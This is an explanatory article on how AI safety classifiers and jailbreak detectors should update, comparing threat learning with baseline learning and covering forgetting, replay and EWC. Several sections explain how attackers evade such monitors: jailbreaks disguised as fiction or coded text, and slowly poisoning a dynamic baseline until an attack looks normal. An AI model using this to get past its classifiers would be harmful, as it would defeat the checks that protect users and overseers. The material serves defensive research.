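# Should safety classifiers learn threats fast and normality slowly?

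## What would it mean to learn threats and normality at different speeds?

A safety classifier is a model that labels the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system as acceptable or harmful. It typically runs beside a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and stops or escalates whatever it labels harmful. It is often used to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get an LLM to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the AI company Anthropic. The system checks each reply together with the prompt, because a reply written in riddles or code words can look harmless by itself. A first stage that uses little compute checks all the traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of production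 traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version.

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a legitimate item and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. Computer security has long treated the two as a trade-off. According to the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, lowering one usually raises the other. (Anthropic's 0.05% is not a false positive rate, because it includes real attacks too.) The harm from a false positive also depends on what happens after the item is flagged. Anthropic can let its first stage raise many false alarms because that stage only escalates and never refuses.

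Developers keep the classifier separate from the LLM partly so that they can change it more often. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a frontier LLM is slow and expensive, and that its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. A classifier can be far smaller. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated pipeline at the Chinese security company Sangfor adapts a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 hours with the manual process.

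Once a classifier can change within a day, its operator has to decide which parts should change that fast. One option is to quickly update its threat knowledge (what it has learned about attacks and harmful requests) and slowly update its baseline (what it treats as normal, acceptable behaviour). Several quite different designs fit this description.

### Attack lists and models of normal activity

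The distinction between threats and normality goes back to intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers and networks for break-ins. One old design compares events against a list of signatures, which are patterns that correspond to known attacks. It catches those attacks well but is bad at catching new ones, so defenders have to keep adding to the list. NIST gives the example of a signature for malware in an attachment named "freepics.exe", which fails if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe".

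The other design, anomaly detection, starts from a profile of ordinary activity and flags departures from it. A profile might record that web traffic makes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, so that a much higher share raises an alert. This can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also produces many false alarms because legitimate activity is often unusual. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* gives the example of a large monthly file transfer, which looks like an attack if the system built its profile between transfers. A static profile becomes outdated as the network changes, while a dynamic profile stays current by constantly adjusting to new events. That adjustment also gives an attacker a way to influence what the profile treats as normal.

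Some early systems used both designs at once. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes NIDES, an intrusion detector that SRI International, a research institute, built for the US Navy. A set of rules covered every known method of attack, while a statistical component kept a profile of each user and did not rely on assumptions about how intruders behave. The system updated the profiles daily and halved the weight of old data every 30 days. It compared the user's last hundred or so records of each kind of activity with this longer history. NIDES therefore had a fast part and a slow part, but the fast part estimated the user's recent behaviour and contained no knowledge of threats.

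Javitz and Valdes acknowledged that the statistical component flags a user who suddenly opens directories he has every right to open, but misses one who routinely exploits a flaw in the operating system to gain full privileges, because for that user the exploit is normal. A baseline that learns from traffic learns only what usually happens, and deciding what is acceptable takes a separate judgement about what should be allowed.

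*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) takes a modern version of the anomaly approach and argues that defenders who catalogue harms will always trail the attackers. Its detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, then flags any prompt that lies far from the safe ones. It scored well on 18 benchmarks, but the scores are probably somewhat inflated. The safe test prompts came from the same collections as the training data and the harmful ones came from other collections, so a detector could gain points just by telling the collections apart. The detector learns its baseline once and doesn't update it, which puts it at the slow extreme for learning normality.

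### The learning rate

The simplest way to update a baseline is to keep a running average. Let m be the current baseline and x a new observation. After each observation,

m becomes (1 − η)m + ηx

where η, the learning rate, is the weight that one new observation gets. In a real system m and x are long lists of numbers that represent a request or a session, but a single number shows the behaviour. Suppose that the observations have stood at 0 for a long time and then jump to 1 and stay there. After k further observations the baseline has reached 1 − (1 − η)^k.

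| Observations since the change | Baseline with η = 0.2 | Baseline with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The fast baseline (η = 0.2) passes the halfway mark at the fourth observation and the slow one (η = 0.01) at the sixty-ninth. If the jump is a lasting change, the slow baseline stays wrong for much longer. But a single freak value wrongly moves the fast baseline a fifth of the way towards it. Ordinary noise has the same effect on a smaller scale. With independent observations, the baseline's standard deviation settles at √(η/(2 − η)) times that of the observations, or about a third for the fast baseline and about 7% for the slow one.

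The learning rate also determines how much past data effectively counts toward the baseline. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector whose baseline is the centre of the accepted data and which accepts points within a ball around that centre. Its update uses 1/n in place of η, where n is the number of observations in the window, so η = 0.2 corresponds to a window of about 5 observations and η = 0.01 to about 100. Observations lose influence gradually instead of dropping out of the window all at once. An observation k steps back has a weight of η(1 − η)^k, and the latest n observations together carry roughly two thirds of the total weight. If n instead grows with every observation, the baseline becomes the plain average of everything seen so far and gradually stops responding to new data.

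Windows are measured in observations, so how slowly a classifier learns in clock time depends on its traffic. A service that handles a thousand requests a minute runs through a window of 100 in six seconds. To look back over 30 days, it would need an η of about 0.00000002 per request, or it could update in daily batches, as NIDES did. (A 30-day half-life corresponds to roughly η = 0.023 per day, a window of about 44 days, if the volume of activity is steady.) The formula is only a rough guide to classifiers built on neural networks, because they have no single m to update and a training step on one example can change their outputs for unrelated ones.

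### Three readings of the proposal

On one reading, the system has two components, each with its own update speed. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes this design for groups of LLM agents that work together by exchanging messages, where an attacker may slip instructions into the exchange. A set of attack detectors learns at a fast rate. The other component maintains a boundary around normal behaviour, wide enough to hold 95% of past normal activity, and moves the boundary's centre at a slow rate using the formula above. Each rate rises from a small minimum towards a ceiling as its own drift signal rises, and the ceiling is much lower on the normal side. The normal-side signal measures how far current messages have strayed from recent normal traffic, so, oddly, the boundary learns fastest when traffic looks least normal, and only the low ceiling keeps it slow.

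Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 100 rounds, with new attacks and shifting normal behaviour from round 31 onwards, and it outperformed both fixed detectors and one that learned continually. The fixed detectors had trained only on the first 30 rounds, so beating them mostly shows that updating helps. Showing that two speeds help would require a comparison with the same system run at a single speed. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a cruder way to separate the schedules, using a collection of expert classifiers. Developers train a new expert for each new threat and freeze all the existing ones.

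The proposal can also mean a single classifier that is quick to start blocking and slow to start permitting. A handful of confirmed attacks would be enough for it to block a new kind of request the same day, but it would need weeks of accumulated evidence that a blocked kind of request is harmless before allowing it.

The fast part may instead be a store of recent cases beside a slowly trained model. In *LiSA* (2026), the underlying classifier stays fixed while a memory of policies grows from failures that users report. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes what it learns from each attack into a memory and retrieves the relevant entries when a new request arrives, with no retraining. In this design, speed need not depend on whether a case is harmful or acceptable, because the store can take in both kinds quickly while the general model underneath changes slowly.

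These differences matter because a two-class classifier has to label every item either harmful or acceptable, so any region that it newly labels harmful comes out of the region that it used to accept. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) represents harmful and benign inputs by typical points, or prototypes, and labels each new input by its relative distance to them. Put the benign prototype at 0 on a line and the harmful one at 10, so that the boundary falls at 5. A new attack at 4 gets through. Suppose (the published method does not do this) that the harmful prototype moves 20% of the way towards each confirmed example of the attack (η = 0.2), while the benign prototype stays frozen. After two examples the boundary has dropped to 3.9 and the classifier catches the attack. After five it has dropped to 3.0, and the classifier now blocks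 every legitimate request between 3 and 5 that it used to accept. In a classifier like this, fast threat learning shrinks the accepted region even when the baseline is slow or frozen.

Using two separate components reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the system blocks whatever either component flags, a new attack pattern will still block some legitimate requests. But adding the pattern doesn't change the model of normal behaviour, so an operator can check the pattern against that model, or delete the pattern to restore the system's earlier behaviour. A store of cases can have the same problem as the single classifier. Choi and colleagues found that memories holding only attacks make a classifier more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble those attacks. Each entry in their memory therefore describes both when to block a request and when to permit a similar but benign one.

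Sangfor's pipeline fits poorly with the second reading in particular. For each new threat, it trains the classifier on roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, with many of the benign ones deliberately close to the boundary, so the classifier learns what to permit near the threat as fast as what to block. Ming and colleagues also found that on an unfamiliar threat the old classifier sometimes misses attacks and sometimes blocks too much. A classifier that was quick to learn what to block and slow to learn what to permit would be slow to correct the overblocking.

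### The case for two speeds and the main objection

Still, there is a serious case for the proposal. Attackers adapt their methods to the defences they meet, and new techniques can appear within days. Legitimate use may change more gradually, though that has to be measured. If it does, a short window suits threats and a long window suits legitimate use, because a long window averages out noise and loses little when behaviour barely changes. Zhang and colleagues add that gradual recalibration gives a system a better chance of distinguishing real changes in behaviour from those an attacker has induced.

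The strongest reason to learn threats faster than normality is probably that the threat data is vetted. At Sangfor, security staff confirm each new threat before the classifier learns from it, and they supply at least 30 examples of each new jailbreak technique. A baseline that learns from live traffic gets no such check. Kloft and Laskov note that online detectors take in data without any verification, so outsiders can contribute to it. A low learning rate, η, limits how much any one item can change the baseline. In their ball-shaped model, a single accepted item can shift the centre by at most η times the radius, which is 20% of the radius at η = 0.2 and 1% at η = 0.01.

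But an attacker can send more than one item. In 2007, NIST described how an attacker can begin with small amounts of malicious activity and increase them slowly enough that a dynamic profile may learn the activity as normal. In Kloft and Laskov's version, the attacker keeps submitting items at the edge of the accepted region, on the side where the real attack lies. The detector accepts each one and moves its centre slightly in that direction, until the accepted region includes the attack itself. With a lower η, the attacker needs more items, but whether it limits the attack in any other way depends on what else constrains the attacker.

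A slow baseline is also slow to recover. If the attacker stops and legitimate traffic resumes as before, then after twenty observations a baseline with η = 0.2 has lost about 99% of the shift the attacker caused, while one with η = 0.01 still retains 82% of it.

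## Why does fast learning damage what a classifier already knows?

Updating everything quickly would avoid the long recovery of a slow baseline, but it would also make a running average noisier. It can do much more harm to a neural network, because training on new examples can erase what the network learned from old ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is one half of the stability-plasticity dilemma, which was named in 1980 by Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain.

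Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, gives the example that people can learn to recognise a new friend without suddenly forgetting what their family looks like. A learning system can fail to do this by forgetting what it knew, or by becoming so stable that it can no longer learn anything new. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* notes that researchers have mostly studied the two failures separately. A safety classifier that keeps learning for years could suffer from both.

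### Opening a new category instead of rewriting an old one

Grossberg's own answer, adaptive resonance theory (ART), dates from 1976. An ART network sorts inputs into categories, and each category has a prototype, the set of features that the network expects its members to have. When an input arrives, the network picks the category that responds most strongly and compares the input with its prototype. Let |I| be the number of features active in the input and |X*| the number of those that the prototype also contains. The match is good enough if

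|X*| / |I| ≥ ρ

where ρ, the vigilance, is a setting between 0 and 1. If the match passes, the input updates the category. If it fails, the network suppresses that category for the moment and tries another, and if no existing category passes, it starts a new one.

Suppose a request has ten active features, seven of which appear in the prototype of an existing category. At ρ = 0.6, the request joins that category, and the prototype loses any features the request lacks. At ρ = 0.8, the prototype doesn't change, and the request starts a new category unless another existing one fits better.

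The protection comes from this test and doesn't depend on learning slowly. In *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, Carpenter and Grossberg (1993) describe ART networks as stable under either fast or slow learning, whatever the order of the inputs. Versions that learn from labels also raise the vigilance after a wrong prediction, by just enough to force a search for a better category. In a safety classifier built this way, an attack that had been misclassified as a harmless story would get its own category. The prototype for harmless stories would not change, although some harmless stories might now fit the new category better. High vigilance uses more memory because it produces many narrow categories, in the extreme case one per example, and the network can add categories only until it runs out of capacity.

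### What happens when all knowledge shares the same weights

Developers build most safety classifiers from language models, which have no such test. These models store what they learn in a shared set of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next, and a training step can change any of them. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how much damage this can do.

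French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes an experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a standard network on 17 addition facts involving the number one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 equivalent facts for the number two, without further practice on the ones. Within one to five rounds of training on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they were down to 1%, and by round 15 the network got none right. McCloskey and Cohen tried other learning rates, more units and freezing some of the connections, but none of these solved the problem. People forget more gradually, as in a 1959 experiment where volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

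The 1989 result probably overstates the danger for a modern classifier. Later researchers found that a network that seems to have forgotten everything can often, though not always, relearn it very quickly. French also reports that interference shrinks or disappears when a network has first trained on a broad sample of a domain with a regular structure, because new examples then resemble what it already knows. A classifier built on a pretrained language model has that advantage. Still, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn continually. French traces forgetting largely to overlap between the network's internal representations of old and new items, and attackers deliberately create such overlap in safety classifiers by wording their prompts to look like legitimate requests.

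A classifier with two weights can show how this damage happens. Suppose it checks a request for two features, a story setting (x₁) and coded text (x₂), each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it blocks anything above 0.5. The weights are w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, so it accepts an ordinary story (0.3) and an ordinary piece of coded text (0.1). A new jailbreak that hides a harmful request in coded text inside a story scores 0.4, so the classifier accepts it too.

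The operator now trains the classifier to give the jailbreak a score of 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the feature that the weight multiplies:

wᵢ becomes wᵢ + η(1 − score)xᵢ

The error is 0.6, so with η = 0.5 each weight rises by 0.3. The weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the jailbreak scores 1. But an ordinary story now scores 0.6, so the classifier blocks it, even though its owner gave it no new training data on ordinary stories.

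A lower learning rate leads to the same final weights. With η = 0.05 the weights slowly approach the same 0.6 and 0.4, because every step on the jailbreak raises both equally. Smaller steps give the operator more chances to stop before the classifier starts rejecting stories. At weights of 0.36 and 0.16 it catches the jailbreak and still accepts stories, but the operator will only know to stop there by testing on stories.

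*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) found that training on a new task disproportionately changes a network in the ways that most affect old tasks. Nearly 10% of the updates for a new task lay along the 0.06% of directions to which the old task was most sensitive, well over a hundred times the share expected by chance. Random changes to the weights showed no such concentration.

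### Replay and weight penalties

Replay and weight penalties, two common remedies, can both repair the two-weight classifier if the operator sets them up well. The table shows the scores after training has settled.

| Training | Weights | Jailbreak | Ordinary story | Ordinary coded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40 (missed) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Jailbreak alone | 0.60, 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 (wrongly blocked) | 0.40 |
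| Jailbreak, with replay of stories | 0.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 (wrongly blocked) |
| Jailbreak, with replay of stories and coded text | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Jailbreak, with a moderate penalty (λ = 2) | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Jailbreak, with a heavy penalty (λ = 20) | 0.33, 0.13 | 0.45 (missed) | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. The classifier gets everything right when those examples include both kinds of ordinary request, stories and coded text. If they include only stories, training puts all the weight on coded text, and the classifier instead starts blocking ordinary requests that use it. Replay reliably protects only what it includes, so an operator's sample needs to cover past attacks and legitimate uses, even rare ones.

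Keeping such a sample takes storage. *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (McCaffary, 2021) describes a method called REMIND that stores compressed internal representations of images instead of the images themselves, which fits a million examples into memory that would otherwise hold 20,000. Another approach trains a second model to generate imitations of the old data. For safety classifiers, the stored examples may also be users' private conversations, and their labels can go out of date. If a developer changes its policy on what is acceptable, replaying the old labels trains the classifier on the old policy.

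Weight penalties avoid storing examples. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). After the network has learned an old task A, EWC saves its weights θ*_A and estimates how important each one is to that task. Training on a new task B then minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

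where L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, Fᵢ is the importance of weight i, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The second term works like a set of springs that pull each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most. Fᵢ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In practice, developers take a sample of old data, compute how sharply the log-probability of the answers responds to each weight, and average the squares. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 images were enough for a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures.

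In the two-weight example, L_B is half the squared error on the jailbreak, and both weights have an importance of 1. At λ = 2 the classifier catches the jailbreak without flagging the stories. At λ = 20 the penalty for changing the weights is so strong that the jailbreak still gets through. Choosing λ therefore poses the same dilemma as before, and an operator who has thrown away the old examples has no good way to check the choice.

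EWC has to store an importance value for every weight. *Continual Learning* (2020) explains that this is already a simplification, since the full matrix would have as many entries as the square of the number of weights. For a classifier the size of Sangfor's, EWC would have to store 1.7 billion importance values and a copy of the 1.7 billion old weights. A more serious worry is that EWC may fail at the task safety classifiers need it for. McCaffary cites experiments by Kemker and colleagues in which EWC could not learn new classes one after another as data accumulated. A growing list of threat categories presents much the same problem.

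### Giving a new threat its own module

Another way to protect old weights is to freeze them and store new knowledge in separate weights. Progressive networks add a new network for each task, which can use the features that earlier networks learned. This avoids forgetting, but the system grows with each task.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* applies the idea to safety classifiers. Its system, RouteGuard, has five experts with 0.6 billion parameters each. They cover agent safety (harmful actions by AI systems that use tools), cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. A router reads each conversation and sends it to one or more experts, or to none if it looks safe. The system flags the conversation if any of the chosen experts flags it.

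RouteGuard's developers tested it on 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, relabelled to fit 15 categories of harm. On data from the same sources as the training set, the version with an 8-billion-parameter router barely beat the best single classifiers. Both got 89.2% right when separating safe from unsafe conversations. For naming the kind of harm, RouteGuard scored 72.2 and the best single classifier 71.8 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. RouteGuard's lead was larger on two sources kept out of training, where it got 87.1% against 84.8% for safe versus unsafe and an F1 of 53.0 against 46.4 for the kind of harm.

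Even within their own domains, not all the experts beat a single classifier of the same size. The agent-safety expert scored 94.4 against the single classifier's 80.6, and the physical-harm expert scored 78.6 against 73.1, but the expert on non-violent misconduct scored slightly lower, at 81.5 against 82.6.

These figures describe systems that learned all the domains at once. To simulate new threats, the developers introduced the domains one at a time. Single classifiers trained this way got worse at naming the kind of harm. RouteGuard, which trained a new expert each time and froze the others, kept more of its performance. This is good evidence that plain sequential training damages a safety classifier, but weaker evidence that freezing experts reduces the damage, because RouteGuard's router also trained on a 20% sample from all the domains at each step. The single classifiers had no such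 sample, so some of RouteGuard's advantage may come from replay, which is repeated training on examples from earlier domains. A single classifier with access to the same 20% would have been a useful control.

Even with the experts frozen, the system's decisions can change, because the router makes much of the distinction between acceptable and harmful conversations and is retrained for every new threat. If the retrained router starts to treat an old kind of attack as safe, the expert that would have recognised it never receives it. Each new expert also has to train on safe conversations as well as harmful ones, so that it learns what not to flag. So although RouteGuard isolates new threats from old ones, it still learns about normality each time it learns about a threat.

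### Starting again, and networks that stop learning

The most direct remedy is to discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, call this the most common way to bring in substantial new data. It can cost millions of dollars for a large language model and far less for a small classifier. But the operator has to keep all the old data and test everything again, because the new model may behave differently on any input. SESG, a safety classifier system in production use, does this more cheaply by retraining from its base model in each round.

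Restarting has another advantage, because a network that keeps training for long enough can lose the ability to learn at all, as Dohare and colleagues found. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Early in the series, networks got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, and this happened at every learning rate the team tried.

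This loss of plasticity is separate from forgetting, since each test covered only the task the network had just been trained on. Replay doesn't prevent it. In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 classes of image, five more at a time, while still training on all the earlier classes. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

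Nor does the task have to change. A simulated ant-like robot that was learning to walk on a surface with constant friction improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt. (The data does shift in such a case, because a robot that walks differently has different experiences.)

In the failing networks, many units had become almost permanently inactive, and the rest had become less diverse. In the robot's network, the weights also kept growing. Some standard training tools, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse. Shrinking the weights slightly at each step helped, as did adding small random changes. The best results came from continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny proportion of the least-used units to new random values. It eliminated the loss in the 100-class experiment. In a safety classifier, however,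 it might reset a unit that is little used because it recognises a rare attack, and image tests would not reveal this side effect.

Researchers are still working out why networks lose plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations that involve dormant units, the curvature of the loss, and noise combined with curvature. It is clearer that reducing loss of plasticity need not reduce forgetting. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a different activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) reduced the loss of plasticity but did not fix catastrophic forgetting. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that linear networks, even deep ones, don't lose plasticity. A baseline that is just a running average shouldn't lose it either, since with a constant η it responds to the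 millionth observation exactly as it did to the first.

A slow baseline inside a deep network is at greater risk because it may lag behind legitimate use and eventually lose the ability to adapt to it. The low learning rate would not cause this loss, since fast learners lost plasticity too, but it would not prevent it either, and it could plausibly happen to a baseline that its operator adjusts for years and never restarts. The risk is probably small for current safety classifiers. A classifier that took on a new task every day would need about five and a half years to reach 2,000 tasks, and Dohare and colleagues studied image and robot-control networks because a systematic study of large language models would have required too much computation.

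### Old knowledge and normality are different things

All this is a good reason to protect what a classifier already knows from new updates, but it doesn't follow that the classifier should learn threats fast and normality slowly. Both of McCloskey and Cohen's sets were addition facts. The damage came from learning one after the other in the same weights, and would have been much the same with the order reversed. A safety classifier's old knowledge includes the attacks it has already learned, and a hasty update for a new threat can erase those as easily as knowledge of legitimate requests. When the single classifiers in the RouteGuard experiment got worse at naming the kind of harm, they were losing threat knowledge.

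The remedies also treat threats and normality alike. EWC limits changes to the weights that old answers depended on, whether those answers were "harmful" or "acceptable". Replay needs examples of both. ART's vigilance test measures only how well an input fits an existing category. Complementary learning systems, the theory that the brain pairs a fast learner with a slow one, is a better precedent for two speeds, though in that theory the fast learner handles particular episodes and the slow one handles general structure.

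There is even a case for the opposite arrangement, with a long memory for threats and a short one for the baseline. Grossberg says that ART should not govern the brain's control of movement, because forgetting is useful there. The settings that suited an infant's body would be wrong for an adult's. Old attacks remain dangerous for as long as someone can reuse them, so a classifier should remember them as people remember familiar faces. A statistical picture of last year's traffic is more like the infant's settings. The analogy works only for a baseline that describes what users usually do, because a judgement about what they should be allowed to do doesn't expire when the traffic changes.

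## Do brains and immune systems learn danger and normality at different speeds?

Complementary learning systems (CLS) theory, the best-known case for two speeds of learning, began as an explanation of amnesia. In the 1950s surgeons removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from a patient known as H.M. Afterwards he could barely form new memories of events and had lost his memories of the preceding weeks and months, but his older memories and his intelligence seemed intact. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, concluded from this and similar cases that the hippocampus first stores the memory of an experience, which then passes gradually into the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that handles perception, language and general knowledge.

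Animal experiments suggest the same thing. In 1992 Kim and Fanselow gave rats electric shocks in a chamber, then destroyed the hippocampus after different delays. Rats operated on within a day showed no sign of remembering the chamber, while rats operated on later showed much more fear when they returned to it. The older memory survived better than the fresh one, which is the reverse of ordinary forgetting and suggests that the memory had moved out of the hippocampus.

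### A fast store and a slow learner

In the theory, the hippocampus and neocortex learn at different speeds because they store things differently. The hippocampus represents each experience with a small set of active neurons that respond to particular combinations of features. Two similar events share few of these neurons, so storing one barely disturbs the other, and a fragment of an event can bring back the rest. The neocortex makes small changes to many connections at once and represents similar things with overlapping patterns.

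The overlap makes generalisation possible. McClelland and colleagues trained a network on simple facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. They then taught it one fact about sparrows, that they are birds. The network could also answer questions about sparrows with facts that are true of both robins and canaries, because it had come to represent all three birds similarly.

Overlap also exposes a network to catastrophic forgetting, which the same team demonstrated with penguins, birds that can swim but not fly. For focused learning, they trained an already trained network repeatedly on the penguin facts alone. For interleaved learning, they mixed those facts with all the old ones. Focused learning was quicker, but the network started to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent even plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, but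 its answers about birds got much worse. With interleaved learning, the network learned the penguin facts gradually, with almost no damage to what it had learned before.

The learning rate was the same in both conditions, so the protection came from the mixture. McClelland and colleagues give separate reasons for a low rate in the neocortex. It averages out noise, and it helps in a network with several layers, where the best change to one connection depends on all the others and large steps tend to undo each other.

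The hippocampus can store the memory of the penguin while this happens. During rest and sleep it reactivates recent experiences, and each reactivation gives the neocortex one more training example among many. In 1995 there was little direct evidence that this replay reached the neocortex. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) cites later rat studies in which disrupting the bursts of hippocampal activity that carry replay impaired the transfer to the neocortex.

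The 1995 paper also gives a simple mathematical version. The hippocampal trace of an experience has a strength S_h, which decays at a rate D_h per day. The neocortical trace, S_c, changes each day by

C·S_h(1 − S_c) − D_c·S_c

where C is the rate of consolidation and D_c the rate at which the neocortex forgets. The values that best fit Kim and Fanselow's rats are D_h = 0.05, C = 0.04 and D_c = 0.011. With these, the hippocampal trace falls from 0.8 to about 0.3 over three weeks, while the neocortical trace climbs from 0.03 to roughly the same level. If the hippocampal trace fades too quickly, details that occurred only once never reach the neocortex. A safety classifier with a temporary store of cases would have the same problem if its operator deleted cases before the slower model had trained on them.

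### New facts that fit, and facts that should stay in the store

Later experiments showed that the neocortex can sometimes learn fast. Kumaran and colleagues describe rats that spent several weeks learning to find food at six places in an arena, each cued by a different flavour. The rats then learned two new pairs of flavour and place from a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats in an unfamiliar arena did not learn this quickly.

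McClelland reproduced the effect in the kind of network that had trouble learning about penguins. When he taught it about a new bird that flies, it learned quickly without forgetting anything. When the new bird could swim but not fly, the network learned much more slowly and needed the new facts interleaved with old ones, although the learning rate was the same. Kumaran and colleagues therefore say the neocortex's learning speed depends on how well new information fits existing knowledge, and they no longer describe the neocortex as slow.

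A new attack that resembles old ones fits what a safety classifier has already learned, just as another flying bird fits what a person knows about birds. A jailbreak written to pass as ordinary fiction is more like a penguin, because it contradicts what the classifier has learned about requests that look like fiction. If the analogy holds, the attacks that get past a classifier most easily also do the most damage to its earlier learning when its operator quickly trains the shared weights on them.

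Weinan Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much the neocortex should take over. Their mathematical model has a "notebook" that stores examples exactly and a "student" network that trains on replays from it. When the examples are noisy, a student that trains for too long learns the noise and gets worse at predicting new cases. The best policy is to consolidate a memory only as far as this improves those predictions and to leave the unpredictable details in the notebook. The brain would need some way to judge what is predictable, and the model doesn't establish that it has one. The principle is still useful for a classifier, which should learn a technique that attackers use repeatedly, while an odd string of characters that worked once could stay in a store of cases permanently.

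### Particular and general, dangerous and safe

The theory's distinction between particular and general cuts across the one between harmful and acceptable, and a classifier has to learn all four combinations.

| | Harmful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Particular | A jailbreak that someone reported this morning | A new kind of school assignment that the classifier wrongly blocked this morning |
| General | Attackers often hide requests in coded text | Most fiction about crime is harmless |

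A classifier modelled on CLS would learn the top row quickly and the bottom row slowly. One that learned threats fast and normality slowly would learn the left column quickly and the right column slowly. Both would learn this morning's jailbreak quickly and harmless crime fiction slowly. They would differ on the school assignment, which the CLS classifier would store at once, and on the general lesson about coded text, which it would learn gradually alongside plenty of harmless coded text.

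In the revised theory, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus replays significant events, including dangerous ones, more often than their frequency would justify. A child who has met many friendly dogs and then one aggressive dog needs to remember the exception, and extra replay stops the typical cases from swamping it. But rewarding, surprising and informative events would get extra replay too. An operator who followed this rule would give extra weight both to a serious attack and to an important legitimate use that the classifier had been blocking.

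The theory may be of limited use as a guide to engineering. Not everyone accepts it as an account of the brain, and developers have options that brains lack. An animal meets its experiences one after another, but a developer who has kept the old data can mix it with the new data from the start of training. If retraining a small classifier takes a day, the developer needs a fast store mainly for that day. The store becomes more valuable when retraining is slow or the old data is no longer available.

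### Machines with a fast and a slow learner

*DualNet* (Pham, Liu and Hoi, 2021) is an image classifier based on complementary learning systems (CLS) theory. Its slow network trains without labels on a small memory of past images. It learns to represent two altered versions of each image alike, while keeping the parts of the representation from duplicating each other. A smaller, fast network learns from labelled images and, for each new image, computes multipliers that strengthen or weaken the slow network's features.

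"Slow" is a loose description here, because the slow network trains more often than the fast one in the main experiments. It gets three rounds of training on stored images before each new batch of labelled images arrives, and errors on the labelled images then adjust both networks. As in CLS, the networks differ in what they learn, with the slow one learning general features and the fast one learning particular labels.

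Pham, Liu and Hoi (2022) report fuller results in *Continual Learning, Fast and Slow*. Each system learned a series of tasks in a single pass and then took a test on all of them. In some tests the system knew which task each image came from, so it only had to choose among that task's classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Task known? | DualNet | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
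| Split miniImageNet | Yes | 73.2 | 68.0 |
| Split miniImageNet | No | 36.9 | 28.3 |
| CORE50 | Yes | 57.6 | 54.2 |
| CORE50 | No | 38.8 | 28.1 |
| Split ImageNet | No | 14.9 | 13.7 |

A safety classifier isn't told what kind of threat it is about to see, so the tests with unknown tasks are more relevant. DualNet's lead in those tests is large on two of the three benchmarks, but its accuracy is still below 40%. The small lead on ImageNet comes from a single run and could be due to chance.

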